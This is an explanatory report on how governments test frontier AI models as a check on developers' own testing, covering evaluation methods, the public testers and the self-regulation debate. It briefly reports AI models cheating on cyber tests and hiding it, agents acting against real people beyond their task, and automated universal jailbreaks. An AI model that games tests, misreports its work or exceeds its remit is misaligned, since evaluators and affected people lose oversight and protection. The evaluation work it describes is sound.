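# Government testing of advanced AI models as a check on companies' own testing

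## Who tests advanced AI models, and what a test involves

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The companies that build these models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, test them before release for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone break into a bank's network or make a nerve agent. Since late 2023, several governments have set up their own teams to test the same models. Supporters hope a public tester can act as a counterweight, meaning that it can reach its own conclusion about a model and make that conclusion count against the developer's. Some people would instead leave testing to developers or private assessors, and others want governments to test only for threats to the state.

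### From training to release

A company training a new model runs the earliest tests itself. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, published by the industry's association, the Frontier Model Forum, describes these tests as procedures for finding out whether a model can do things that would endanger the public, such as helping to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or posing advanced cyber threats. Many companies have written down in advance which results would worry them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the evaluation group METR, counted twelve companies with published safety policies. Every policy in the survey's original 2024 edition relied on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that the company treats as warning signs. These tests count as in-house testing, as does work by contractors whom the company chooses and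 pays.

The company also adds safeguards (training, filters and monitoring) meant to stop the model from giving dangerous help. For example, it may train a chatbot to refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent, and use a separate program to scan conversations and cut off dangerous ones. The company then runs more in-house tests to see whether the safeguards work.

Before releasing a model, the company may let outsiders test it. Some are independent assessors, who work for neither the developer nor a government agency. Others are government teams, whose work at this stage is called pre-deployment testing. By May 2026, the US government's testing center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

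Outside testers usually have little time. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published in 2024 by Britain's AI Security Institute, describes a way of dividing it among three tiers of tests. Light, automated tests come first and take one to two weeks, including checks and reporting. If the results are surprising, testers spend another week or two on manual work. A serious jump in ability triggers the third tier, which involves teams of experts and sometimes trials with human volunteers, and can take several more weeks. The institute called this an ideal that it was still working towards. On this schedule, a tester with a month would probably finish the first two tiers but might not finish the third.

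When the model comes out, the company publishes a system card, a report that describes the tests and their results. The company writes the whole card, including any account of outsiders' work. For example, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists several vulnerabilities the British testers found.

In 2024, Britain's AI Security Institute gave several reasons to test a model again after release. The developer may connect it to web search or let customers train it further, and outside researchers may find new ways to improve its performance or bypass its safeguards. Lately the bigger worry has been the period before release. The institute wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge earlier, during development. A test just before public release comes late if the company's staff have already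 been using the model.

### Inside an evaluation

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes a recent example called DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI built with the US center. DualChem is meant to estimate uplift, the help a model gives a person beyond what that person already knows. Experts chose questions with both harmless and harmful uses, on subjects such as molecular design and synthesis procedures, and evaluators with doctoral-level training reviewed them. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which typically got about half the questions right, and the best got about 67%. Scale kept the questions unpublished because models can learn a widely circulated test and then score well without being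 any better at chemistry. This is one reason governments want tests that developers haven't seen.

Question sets like this are cheap to run in bulk, but they don't closely resemble real use. The AI Security Institute therefore used automated results as a guide to where slower methods were needed. In agent evaluations, testers give the model tools and a long task. A common format is "capture the flag", in which the model has to break into a target computer and find a hidden piece of text. In expert red teaming, a specialist spends hours probing the model, either step by step through a planned scenario or with an open-ended goal such as making a lot of money. Human uplift studies compare people who use the model with people who have only existing tools such as internet search. These studies come closest to measuring how much a model would help someone misuse it, but they take too long to run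 for every danger.

Much of a tester's skill goes into elicitation, which means getting the best performance a model is capable of. A tester can reword the prompt, train the model a bit further on similar tasks, or build scaffolding, which is software around the model that gives it tools and lets it process what it finds. Without this work, a failed test could mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the tester didn't try hard enough. In mid-2026 the AI Security Institute reported that just raising the cap on how much computing an agent could use changed its measured ability, and changed how fast the most advanced models appeared to be improving. Elicitation inflates the final score if testers tune their prompts on the same tasks they use for scoring, so the institute keeps the two sets of tasks separate.

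Safeguards make a model's abilities harder to measure. A tester who asks the ordinary version of a model how to culture a dangerous pathogen will probably get a refusal, whether or not the model could give a correct answer. Testers can measure the underlying ability with a reduced-safeguard model, a version with the safeguards weakened or removed. According to NIST, developers frequently supply the US center with such versions.

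### Ability, tendency and safeguards

A test can examine what a model can do, what it tends to do, or whether its safeguards hold. These questions are easy to confuse, and a good answer to one provides little information about the others.

Most public testing so far has measured what models can do. For example, the AI Security Institute has models attempt simulated cyberattacks with many steps. In spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of them. That result doesn't show whether GPT-5.5 would attack anyone unprompted, or whether OpenAI's filters would stop a criminal from using it this way.

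Tests of tendency look at what a model does when nobody has asked it to misbehave. The institute tested five frontier models for cheating on cyber tasks. Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five cheated and most wouldn't admit it when asked. FedScoop reports that in DualChem, models that recognised a question as potentially harmful still answered it in most cases. Scale's researchers had expected models to refuse more often when they judged a question high in risk and low in benefit, but found no such pattern.

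Testers attack a model's safeguards to find out whether they hold. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute introduced an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to comply with a wide range of requests it should refuse. The technique worked against the best-defended systems.

Misuse by users and misbehavior by the model itself need different remedies. Better filters may be enough for a model that knows too much about pathogens, but they will do much less about a model that cheats without being asked to, because there is no bad request to filter out.

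### The public testers

The AI Security Institute (the UK institute) is a research organisation within Britain's science and technology department. It dates from November 2023, the month Britain hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park (1 and 2 November, according to the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*). At the summit, several companies committed to let governments evaluate their models (techUK, 2024). The institute was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. By its own account, it has over 100 technical staff, and its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* says it had evaluated more than 30 models by December 2025. It has no regulatory powers, and its access to new models isn't guaranteed. In September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it for testing, the first time the company had bypassed the institute,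 according to Jones (2026) in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*.

The US center belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. The Biden administration created it as the US AI Safety Institute. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and by October 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It tests models under voluntary agreements with developers and serves as their main point of contact in the federal government. Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026) reported that the center's director resigned in July 2026 after three months and that NIST's director took over as acting head. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the center still had no permanent leader in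 November.

The National Security Agency (NSA), the American intelligence agency that collects foreign communications and protects classified networks, is new to testing advanced AI models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that President Trump gave it the lead in building a classified test of models' cyber abilities through Executive Order 14409 in June 2026. A model that passes the classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", and the government then asks its developer for up to 30 days of access before other trusted partners get it. The NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises this combination of roles. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework,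 keeps details under wraps* that the White House finalised the voluntary testing framework in August without publishing it.

The US center convenes the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a group of experts from across the US government rather than an agency with its own laboratories. Its members advise on national-security concerns, and evaluators from their agencies may join the center's tests.

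The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the EU's AI Act. Developers of the most advanced models must address risks of cyberattack, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and threats to fundamental rights, a longer list than the American one (Xinhua, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*, 2026). The office is the only one of the five with legal force behind its testing of commercial models. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate a model before release, restrict access to it, and fine its developer up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The office sent developers its first formal requests for information three weeks after gaining these powers (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

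### Key dates, November 2023 to December 2026

| Date | Event | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1–2 November 2023 | AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park | UK government |
| November 2023 | Founding of the UK institute | AI Security Institute |
| 2 April 2024 | UK–US agreement on joint testing | AI Security Institute |
| May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit; Frontier AI Safety Commitments | *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* |
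| 1 August 2024 | EU AI Act in force | Xinhua |
| 19 November 2024 | UK–US pre-deployment evaluation of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | AI Security Institute |
| 14 February 2025 | UK institute's change of name | AI Security Institute |
| 5 May 2026 | US center's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | NIST |
| 2 June 2026 | Executive Order 14409 | Congressional Research Service |
| 2 August 2026 | EU AI Office's enforcement powers | Stan |
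| 3 August 2026 | White House voluntary testing framework | Wang |
| 24 August 2026 | EU AI Office's first formal information requests | Mätzler |
| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 release without UK testing | Jones |
| October 2026 | US center under its third name, CAISSI | FedScoop |

### Four conditions for a counterweight

A government tester can be a check on companies' own testing only if it is independent of the developer, competent, and able to access the model, and if its findings have consequences. Strength in one of these doesn't make up for failure in another.

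Independence comes first because a developer has a financial stake in the release. A tester that depends on the developer has a reason to be lenient and may let the developer choose which risks to examine. Independence can be hard to combine with close access, though. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) describes this trade-off for auditors. Seeing more technical information improves their checks but raises the risk of leaks. Keeping the work in-house limits leaks but invites doubts about independence. A government tester has a further problem because it answers to politicians. ABC News reports that officials at the US center were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, and that critics fear someone could soften their findings in deference to the industry. That would give developers indirect influence over the results.

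Without access before release, a tester has to use the version that customers get. It can't easily tell whether the model lacks an ability or a filter is blocking it, and its findings come too late to prevent the release. Skill doesn't solve these problems, and even a competent tester can be denied early access. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the UK institute until American testers had finished with them (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

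An incompetent tester may be worse than none. If testers fail to draw out a model's full capabilities, the model gets low scores that look like evidence of safety, and the developer can then cite a government's reassurance. The EU unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when its powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Testers must also be able to keep the tests themselves under control, and even the UK's experienced AI Security Institute has had trouble with this. During one of its cyber evaluations, AI agents acted against real people, beyond the remit of their task. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most of its evaluation work only after tightening security, according to its report *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

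A finding can have consequences without legal penalties. A developer might fix a flaw or delay a release because a tester it respects has found a problem. But if nobody acts differently because of the finding, the developer's own judgment stands. The US center looks weak on this condition because, according to Transformer, no one in the federal government or at the AI companies has a legal duty to listen to it.

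## The case for governments having their own testers

The weaknesses of today's public testers don't settle whether governments should have testers at all. Supporters give five main reasons, and only the first depends on distrusting the companies. Someone who trusts developers to test honestly and well could still want a public team because it can use state secrets, compare companies, warn officials early, or build expertise inside government.

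### Conflict of interest

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, made the best-known version of this argument a week before the Bletchley Park summit. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) pointed out that the only people testing the safety of AI were the organisations developing it. He added that they were competing to build the best models first, and that even they didn't always understand what their models might become able to do. He argued that the country therefore shouldn't rely on them "marking their own homework", and announced a government institute that would test new models itself.

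The argument depends on two premises. The first, which is hard to dispute, is that a developer loses money when a test delays a release. The second is that testing leaves enough room for judgment that a biased tester could do real harm. A developer chooses which dangers to test for, how hard to work at drawing out a model's abilities, and what score would worry it. It can tilt each choice a little towards release without anyone lying.

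Three years later the complaint is much the same. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), AI safety claims still rest entirely on tests run by companies or by vendors they select. "Entirely" goes too far, since the American and British teams have carried out dozens of evaluations, but the claim fairly describes most of what the public gets to read, because the developer writes the system card.

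Governments have conflicts of interest too. They want their own country's AI companies to succeed, and they are often those companies' customers. The fear that someone might soften the US center's findings is a fear of exactly this, and it's harder to dismiss now that the center has stopped publishing its research, as ABC News reported in November 2026. (Some people see an upside in the center's new closeness to the White House, which could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money.)

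Supporters can answer that a government's interests differ from a developer's, so the two are unlikely to overlook the same things. A government has to deal with the aftermath of a terrorist attack, whichever company's model helped plan it, so it gains nothing from missing a dangerous ability. This argument is strong for terrorism but weaker when the government wants a model released as much as the developer does, perhaps because a foreign rival is close behind.

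### How spot checks deter

A government that distrusts companies' tests can check a sample of them. Under some conditions, the fear of getting caught will deter companies from cheating on the tests it doesn't check.

Suppose a company can save $2 million by quietly leaving out some of its tests. The government checks one release in four and catches half of such omissions in the releases it checks, so the company has a one in eight chance of getting caught. If exposure would cost $20 million in fines, delays and lost customers, the expected loss is $2.5 million, which is more than the company saves. If exposure would cost only $4 million, the expected loss is $0.5 million, and the company gains $1.5 million on average by leaving out the tests.

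With these odds, exposure has to cost more than $16 million to deter. More frequent checks may not make up for weak consequences. If exposure costs $4 million, checking every release raises the expected loss only to $2 million, which equals the saving from skipping tests. A public tester with no penalty behind it may therefore deter very little. The calculation also assumes that the company skips tests on purpose and weighs the odds of being caught. A company that wrongly believes its testing is thorough won't change it, though a spot check might still find the gap.

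American car safety has relied on spot checks since 1968. Carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal standards. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Motor Vehicle Safety* (2020), the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) doesn't approve vehicles before production, although it can order or encourage recalls. Each year, according to NHTSA's *OVSC Mission*, the agency picks vehicles at random, buys them from ordinary dealers to get what a customer would get, and has contract laboratories test them. A failure leads to an investigation and possibly a recall, a public hearing and legal action. Under the rules in eCFR's *Civil penalties for violations of specified provisions of Title 49*, a carmaker can owe up to $27,874 per vehicle, with a ceiling of about $139 million for a related series of violations, which a fault in 5,000 cars is enough to reach.

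Large penalties on paper don't guarantee deterrence. *Motor Vehicle Safety* (1986), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, examined the 39 standards that NHTSA could check by testing. The agency had never tested three of them and hadn't tested another ten for years. When last tested, eight of those ten had higher failure rates than most of the standards it chose to test. NHTSA's lawyers imposed a penalty in only 14 of the 47 cases its inspectors sent them, and some cases took as long as seven years. The Department of Transportation replied that deterrence doesn't require testing every standard and every model each year. That's correct, and the invented example relies on the same idea. But a carmaker who notices that the agency never tests a particular standard faces no chance of exposure on it.

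AI testers lack two things that make spot checks work for cars. NHTSA can buy a car without asking anyone, whereas a developer in Britain or the United States can release a model without a government check first, as Anthropic did in Britain with Claude Mythos 5.1. NHTSA also tests against standards written into law. Most dangers from AI have no comparable standards, so a government would struggle to show that a company had left anything out. Even with cars, a new design can prevent NHTSA from running its usual tests, and NHTSA (2020) confirmed that the maker can still certify such a vehicle. AI testers do have fewer products to check. GAO counted about 400 combinations of make and model a year, far too many to test in full, but only a handful of companies build frontier models, so a public tester could reasonably aim to check every major release.

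### Knowledge only a state has

Some tests require information that companies can't easily get. A tester judging whether a model's advice would help someone make a nerve agent has to know which steps amateurs usually fail at, and governments keep much of that knowledge secret. Knowing what hostile states can already do also helps testers judge whether a model's hacking skills matter.

OpenAI, one of the companies that would face the tests, makes this argument in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for federal law. The blueprint says "no private company can replicate" the government's classified intelligence, secure computing, and expertise in cybersecurity and in defence against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI wants Congress to make the US center permanent and security agencies to lend it staff and data. Under its proposal, once the center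 is competent enough, the most capable models would have to undergo its evaluation before public release.

Sixteen days later the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, published a provision-by-provision reply under the same title, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026). Khan agrees that the government has real assets but questions how much they achieve on their own. A good evaluation also needs access to the model, up-to-date methods and the kind of staff developers employ, and the government has none of these yet. Its secrets are also hard to use, because much of the relevant knowledge sits in agencies outside the Commerce Department, and the clearances and data-sharing arrangements needed to connect those agencies to the center don't exist in usable form. Khan suspects that getting intelligence to the testers may be a bigger problem than gathering it was.

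This is a serious objection, because a state can know something that its testers don't. But the objection is to how the government is organised, which the government can change. The TRAINS Taskforce is a step in that direction, and giving the NSA the classified cyber test puts that test in the agency that holds the secrets. A private company could hire cleared staff, but it couldn't grant itself access to an agency's files.

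Khan also thinks the argument supports having government staff do the reviews, a conclusion OpenAI didn't draw. OpenAI wants the center to certify private assessors, who would carry out regular technical reviews of the largest developers. Governments usually build networks of private assessors when they have too many assessments to do themselves. With roughly five frontier developers to review, Khan argues, government staff might start sooner, work closer to the classified data, and avoid the conflict of interest that arises when a company pays its own assessor. Khan accepts that the workload could grow as companies produce more versions and use more models internally, in which case a mixture of government and private assessors would make sense.

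OpenAI's blueprint would let the government's center test models and recommend fixes, but not block a release. The developer would publish the findings and its response, then decide for itself whether to release the model. If the center missed a legal deadline for any reason, including a lack of staff or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan points out that this rule would constrain companies least when the center was busiest, and suggests a time-limited extension instead. Khan is also sceptical of relying on publicity and lawsuits for the worst dangers, since neither can undo a catastrophe. Eight days after OpenAI's blueprint, Anthropic proposed a stronger system in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests.

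### One test for every company

Developers test their models in different ways, so a minister can't tell which of two models is more dangerous by comparing their system cards. A public tester can give every model the same tasks, with the same tools and number of attempts.

NIST has already done this for face recognition. Whittlestone and Clark (2021), in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, describe how an academic project called Gender Shades found in 2018 that several companies' commercial systems performed unevenly across genders and skin types. IBM updated its system in response. In 2019 NIST published an evaluation of more than a hundred systems, which found significant differences in performance between demographic groups. It also published 1,200 pages of analysis showing specific problems in particular products. Whittlestone and Clark hoped that regular rankings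 of this kind would help buyers choose and push companies to compete on fairness. NIST is now extending its grading work with its AI Technology Evaluation, which will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*).

Foreign models strengthen the case. An American developer could test a Chinese competitor's model, but customers would have good reason to doubt the verdict. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank known as IFP, wants the US center to test open and proprietary models, both domestic and foreign. One question it would like answered is whether foreign models contain backdoors, meaning hidden weaknesses that someone could exploit later, that make them unsafe for critical infrastructure. (The president's budget request for 2027 includes money for evaluating Chinese models.)

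All this shows the value of a common tester, but that tester needn't be a government. Scale AI played that role with DualChem. IFP itself says that industry already excels at testing general abilities, and its staffing plan for the center assigns few people to that work. It still wants the center to run and review such tests, partly as an independent check and partly because the government may need more precise measurements than companies do. Whittlestone and Clark expect that if governments don't build measurement schemes, the private sector will pay for ones that suit its commercial interests. These points have some force, but a state's advantage over a well-funded private tester is probably smallest in comparing models, at least for dangers that don't involve secrets.

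A common test also gives a lot of influence to whoever writes it. OpenAI wants the center to work with developers on ways to measure recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. There is no agreed measure yet. Khan argues that whoever defines the benchmark defines what counts as dangerous, and that a neutral law resting on benchmarks written by industry is in effect an industry regime. A blind spot in the official test would affect every company's models instead of just one company's, and it would have the government's authority behind it. Khan still wants developers involved, because they have much of the expertise. The proposed protections are to publish the methods, have outsiders validate them, and let the public body decide the final wording.

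### Fewer surprises

According to the readiness argument, a government that continuously measures AI's capabilities will have more time to prepare for them. As evidence, IFP cites what happened after Anthropic released Claude Mythos and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in 2026. Both models were much better than earlier ones at carrying out large cyberattacks on their own. The White House hurriedly set up a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chief executives into an impromptu meeting. Weeks after Mythos was released, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, whose job is to defend the country's critical infrastructure, still had no access to it.

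*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose their ability to restrain advanced AI, describes a worse case, in which a company trains and releases a catastrophically dangerous model before officials know it exists. Early measurement can also lead governments to act more cheaply than they would in an emergency. Whittlestone and Clark give the example of a government that notices rapid progress in AI for cyberattacks and puts more money into cyberdefence.

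IFP's example counts partly against its own conclusion, though. By its account, the federal government had more than a year of warning that models were approaching this level, and was still largely unprepared. That looks more like a failure to act than to measure. IFP would answer that the warnings didn't reach officials in a form they could use. Briefings were rare, general and sanitised, because the government had too few experts to answer specific questions, such as whether AI systems already running on its classified networks had exploitable weaknesses. A bank regulator can do little with the news that models are getting better at hacking. A more useful briefing would include a test showing that a particular model can break into a particular kind of system, and an estimate of when criminals will have a similar model.

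Even then, the results have to reach officials who will use them. Whittlestone and Clark wrote in 2021 that the natural way for their proposal to fail was for a government to pay for a measurement body that wasn't connected to the officials who make decisions. They advised starting with small projects for officials who had a clear need for the results.

A government could also get warnings without testing anything. *The Closing Window* recommends that the law require developers to report their models' abilities and any incidents, and protect employees who speak out. That would be cheaper than a laboratory, and it could cover models that a company uses only internally. But the reports would be based on the companies' own tests, so the companies would have the same conflict of interest that worried Sunak, and officials would still need enough expertise to notice when a report looked wrong.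 The paper also acknowledges that benchmarks often fail to capture important abilities, so a government that ran its own tests and watched the scores closely could still miss one.

### Competence to regulate and to buy

A government that can't measure a technology will struggle to write good rules for it. Whittlestone and Clark, who worked at Cambridge University and Anthropic respectively, compared AI with the economy, which governments manage using figures such as inflation. For AI, governments mostly convened experts when something came up, which was too slow and haphazard. Whittlestone and Clark predicted that without better information, AI products would keep surprising policymakers, and "hurried, imprecise, and uninformed lawmaking" would follow.

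They wanted governments to do much of the measuring themselves. In-house work would suit policymakers' needs, produce tools that the government could reuse, and train public servants who could then advise other departments. It would also make the government less dependent on outsiders. Their proposal was modest by current standards, because officials would examine products already on sale, with no more access than an ordinary customer has. Their argument for building government expertise therefore supports having skilled public testers, but it doesn't by itself show that those testers need to see models before release.

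The same skills help a government when it buys AI models. OpenAI proposes that federal agencies stop using frontier models that haven't been through a recognised safety evaluation, and that evaluators test each system as agencies would actually use it, with its safeguards in place. Standards for government purchases can also help with later regulation, as they did with car safety. In the 1960s the General Services Administration, which buys goods for the federal government, issued 17 safety standards for the cars it purchased. According to GAO, NHTSA then adopted some of these when it wrote its first rules for all passenger cars.

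A government that hires outside testers still needs its own staff to judge their work. Contractors carry out all of NHTSA's compliance tests, but an audit by the Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the agency had no documented procedures or training for reviewing their test reports. Whittlestone and Clark accept a good deal of contracting out, provided that the government sets the goals and keeps the core data and tools.

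Another risk is that governments use testing as a reason to put off regulating. Sunak presented the new institute as an alternative to rushing into law, and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they didn't yet fully understand. Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute objected the same day, in Oxford Sparks' *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023), that this was too bleak and ignored a great deal of existing research on how AI works and what harm it does. Whittlestone and Clark had hoped that better measurement would instead let governments regulate faster and step in earlier with a lighter touch. That hasn't happened yet in Britain, where the institute still has no regulatory powers. The EU passed its AI Act first, and its model evaluation unit was still small when its powers to inspect models took effect two years later. A government evidently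 can regulate before it can measure much, but it then has to enforce the law while it is still learning how to test.

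## The case for leaving testing to the developers

Developers already know how to test frontier models, which governments are still learning to do. They also have the model, the specialists and the means to fix the problems they find. People who would leave testing to them argue that a second team in government would mostly add delay and another place for secrets to leak from.

### What a developer has that outsiders lack

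A developer has its model's weights (the billions of numbers, adjusted in training, that determine how the model responds), checkpoints (copies saved during training), and logs of what its models do inside the company. An outside tester usually gets a nearly finished model for a few weeks, but the developer can test each checkpoint and may see a dangerous ability emerging months before release. If the UK institute is right that risks now appear during development, the developer's advantage is growing.

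Training records also help a developer find the cause of a fault. Anthropic gives an example in *System Card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4* (2025). Early versions of Claude Opus 4 were too willing to follow harmful instructions from a business that had built a product on the model. Staff then noticed that they had accidentally left out a set of training examples meant to address this, and further training mostly fixed the problem. An outsider could have caught the misbehavior, but couldn't have found the missing dataset or retrained the model.

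Developers have some reason to test well even without government oversight, because they could be sued if their models cause harm. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that OpenAI faces a class action after its models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic has warned investors that it could face "significant and unpredictable legal claims". But it's unclear which laws apply, and a company can't lose more than it is worth, even if a disaster costs the public far more.

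Companies can also act faster than legislatures. In September 2026 the sponsors of frontier AI laws in New York, Illinois and California asked developers to agree among themselves on a way to pace development that outsiders could verify. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), they explained that the companies had technical expertise and that AI would probably advance faster than governments could act. They added that they didn't see such an agreement as a replacement for government action.

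A supporter of public testing can accept nearly all of this. Developers have to do most of the testing. But the case for leaving all of it to them also depends on the claim that outside checks add too little to be worthwhile. President Trump came close to making that claim in September 2026, when he told reporters, "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models." That is true today, but much of the difficulty comes from limits on access, which the companies could relax.

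### From threshold to release

The release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 is a good example of in-house testing, because the results changed what Anthropic did.

Anthropic had set its danger threshold in advance, in a safety framework called the *Responsible Scaling Policy*. A model would cross the threshold for weapons if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Such a model would need stronger safeguards and tighter security, which Anthropic called AI Safety Level 3.

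Anthropic's staff tested several versions of Claude Opus 4 during training, including some without the usual safeguards. In one trial, participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only basic internet resources, while others could also use a version of Claude with its safeguards removed. An outside firm graded the plans. The average score was 25% without Claude and 63% with Claude Opus 4, each with a margin of error of 13 percentage points. The average with the model was about two and a half times as high, but the margins are wide enough that the true ratio could be considerably higher or lower.

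The policy left the decision to Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive who carries out the policy. Anthropic hadn't established that the model was past the threshold, but it could no longer rule this out, as it had with earlier models, so it applied the Level 3 protections as a precaution. These included separate programs that detect and block conversations about weapons, and limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, which would slow a thief. Anthropic published the system card and a report on the new protections on the day of the release.

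This is evidence for the developers' side, because no law made Anthropic run the trial or act on an ambiguous result, and the protections cost money and sometimes block legitimate users. But Anthropic also decided what counted as adequate protection. Eight days before the release, it had narrowed the Level 3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, such as employees with standing access to the systems that handle the weights. That may have been a sensible judgment about what was achievable, but nobody outside the company had to agree with it.

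### The White House accord

In 2026 self-policing became the official American approach. On September 29, Trump and the leaders of six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general. He praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and called the accord "morally binding".

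The text takes up one page, plus a page of signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that companies should establish:

- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its designers intend) during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should also ensure that models don't hack into systems "in unintended ways".
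- An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that fixes happen.

The accord asks companies to keep watching for dangerous abilities and to let an outsider assess their controls, which isn't the same as testing the model afresh. A company could pass such an audit with weak tests, as long as it ran them reliably. None of the accord's four layers asks a company to give its model to a government tester, publish its results, or hold back a model that does badly. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and accepted that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense.

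Reactions to the accord differed mainly over whether it was a beginning or a substitute for regulation. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, considers it in many ways a positive step towards an industry standard, though one that leaves some questions unanswered. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility". *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026) objects that companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The wording is also soft, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* describes the accord as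 a pledge built on "believe" and "should". In November, ABC News reported that the administration still hadn't said how it would monitor the companies' compliance.

Public opinion doesn't favor trusting the companies. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) cites a poll from mid-September, shortly before the pact, in which 73% of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm to society. It also reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who signed the pact for the company, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump. That doesn't show that donations led the government to choose a voluntary pact, but it gives critics a reason to doubt that the government chose it purely on the merits.

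A self-regulatory organisation could be tougher than the accord. In July 2026 the administration was considering an independent body to vet AI models with industry input, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). It would be based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. In October, Trump put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Clayton may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards.

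FINRA has powers that the accord lacks. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join, and it can fine them or expel them from the business. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, approves its rules. An AI version with the same powers could force developers to test properly while leaving the work to people who understand it. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief AI officer, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* that self-regulation can be effective, but that safety and public trust also require collaboration with the government. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us*, concludes from finance that such organisations can play a narrow role but can't replace public oversight.

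The small number of AI developers further weakens the analogy with FINRA. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms and can punish any one of them without risking much of its money or expertise. An AI organisation with six members would depend on each for a large share of both, and would probably find it hard to discipline the biggest.

### Thresholds, reports and deadlines

A company that polices itself can be lenient when it sets the threshold, when it decides what to publish, and when a deadline approaches. There are documented examples of each from 2025 and 2026.

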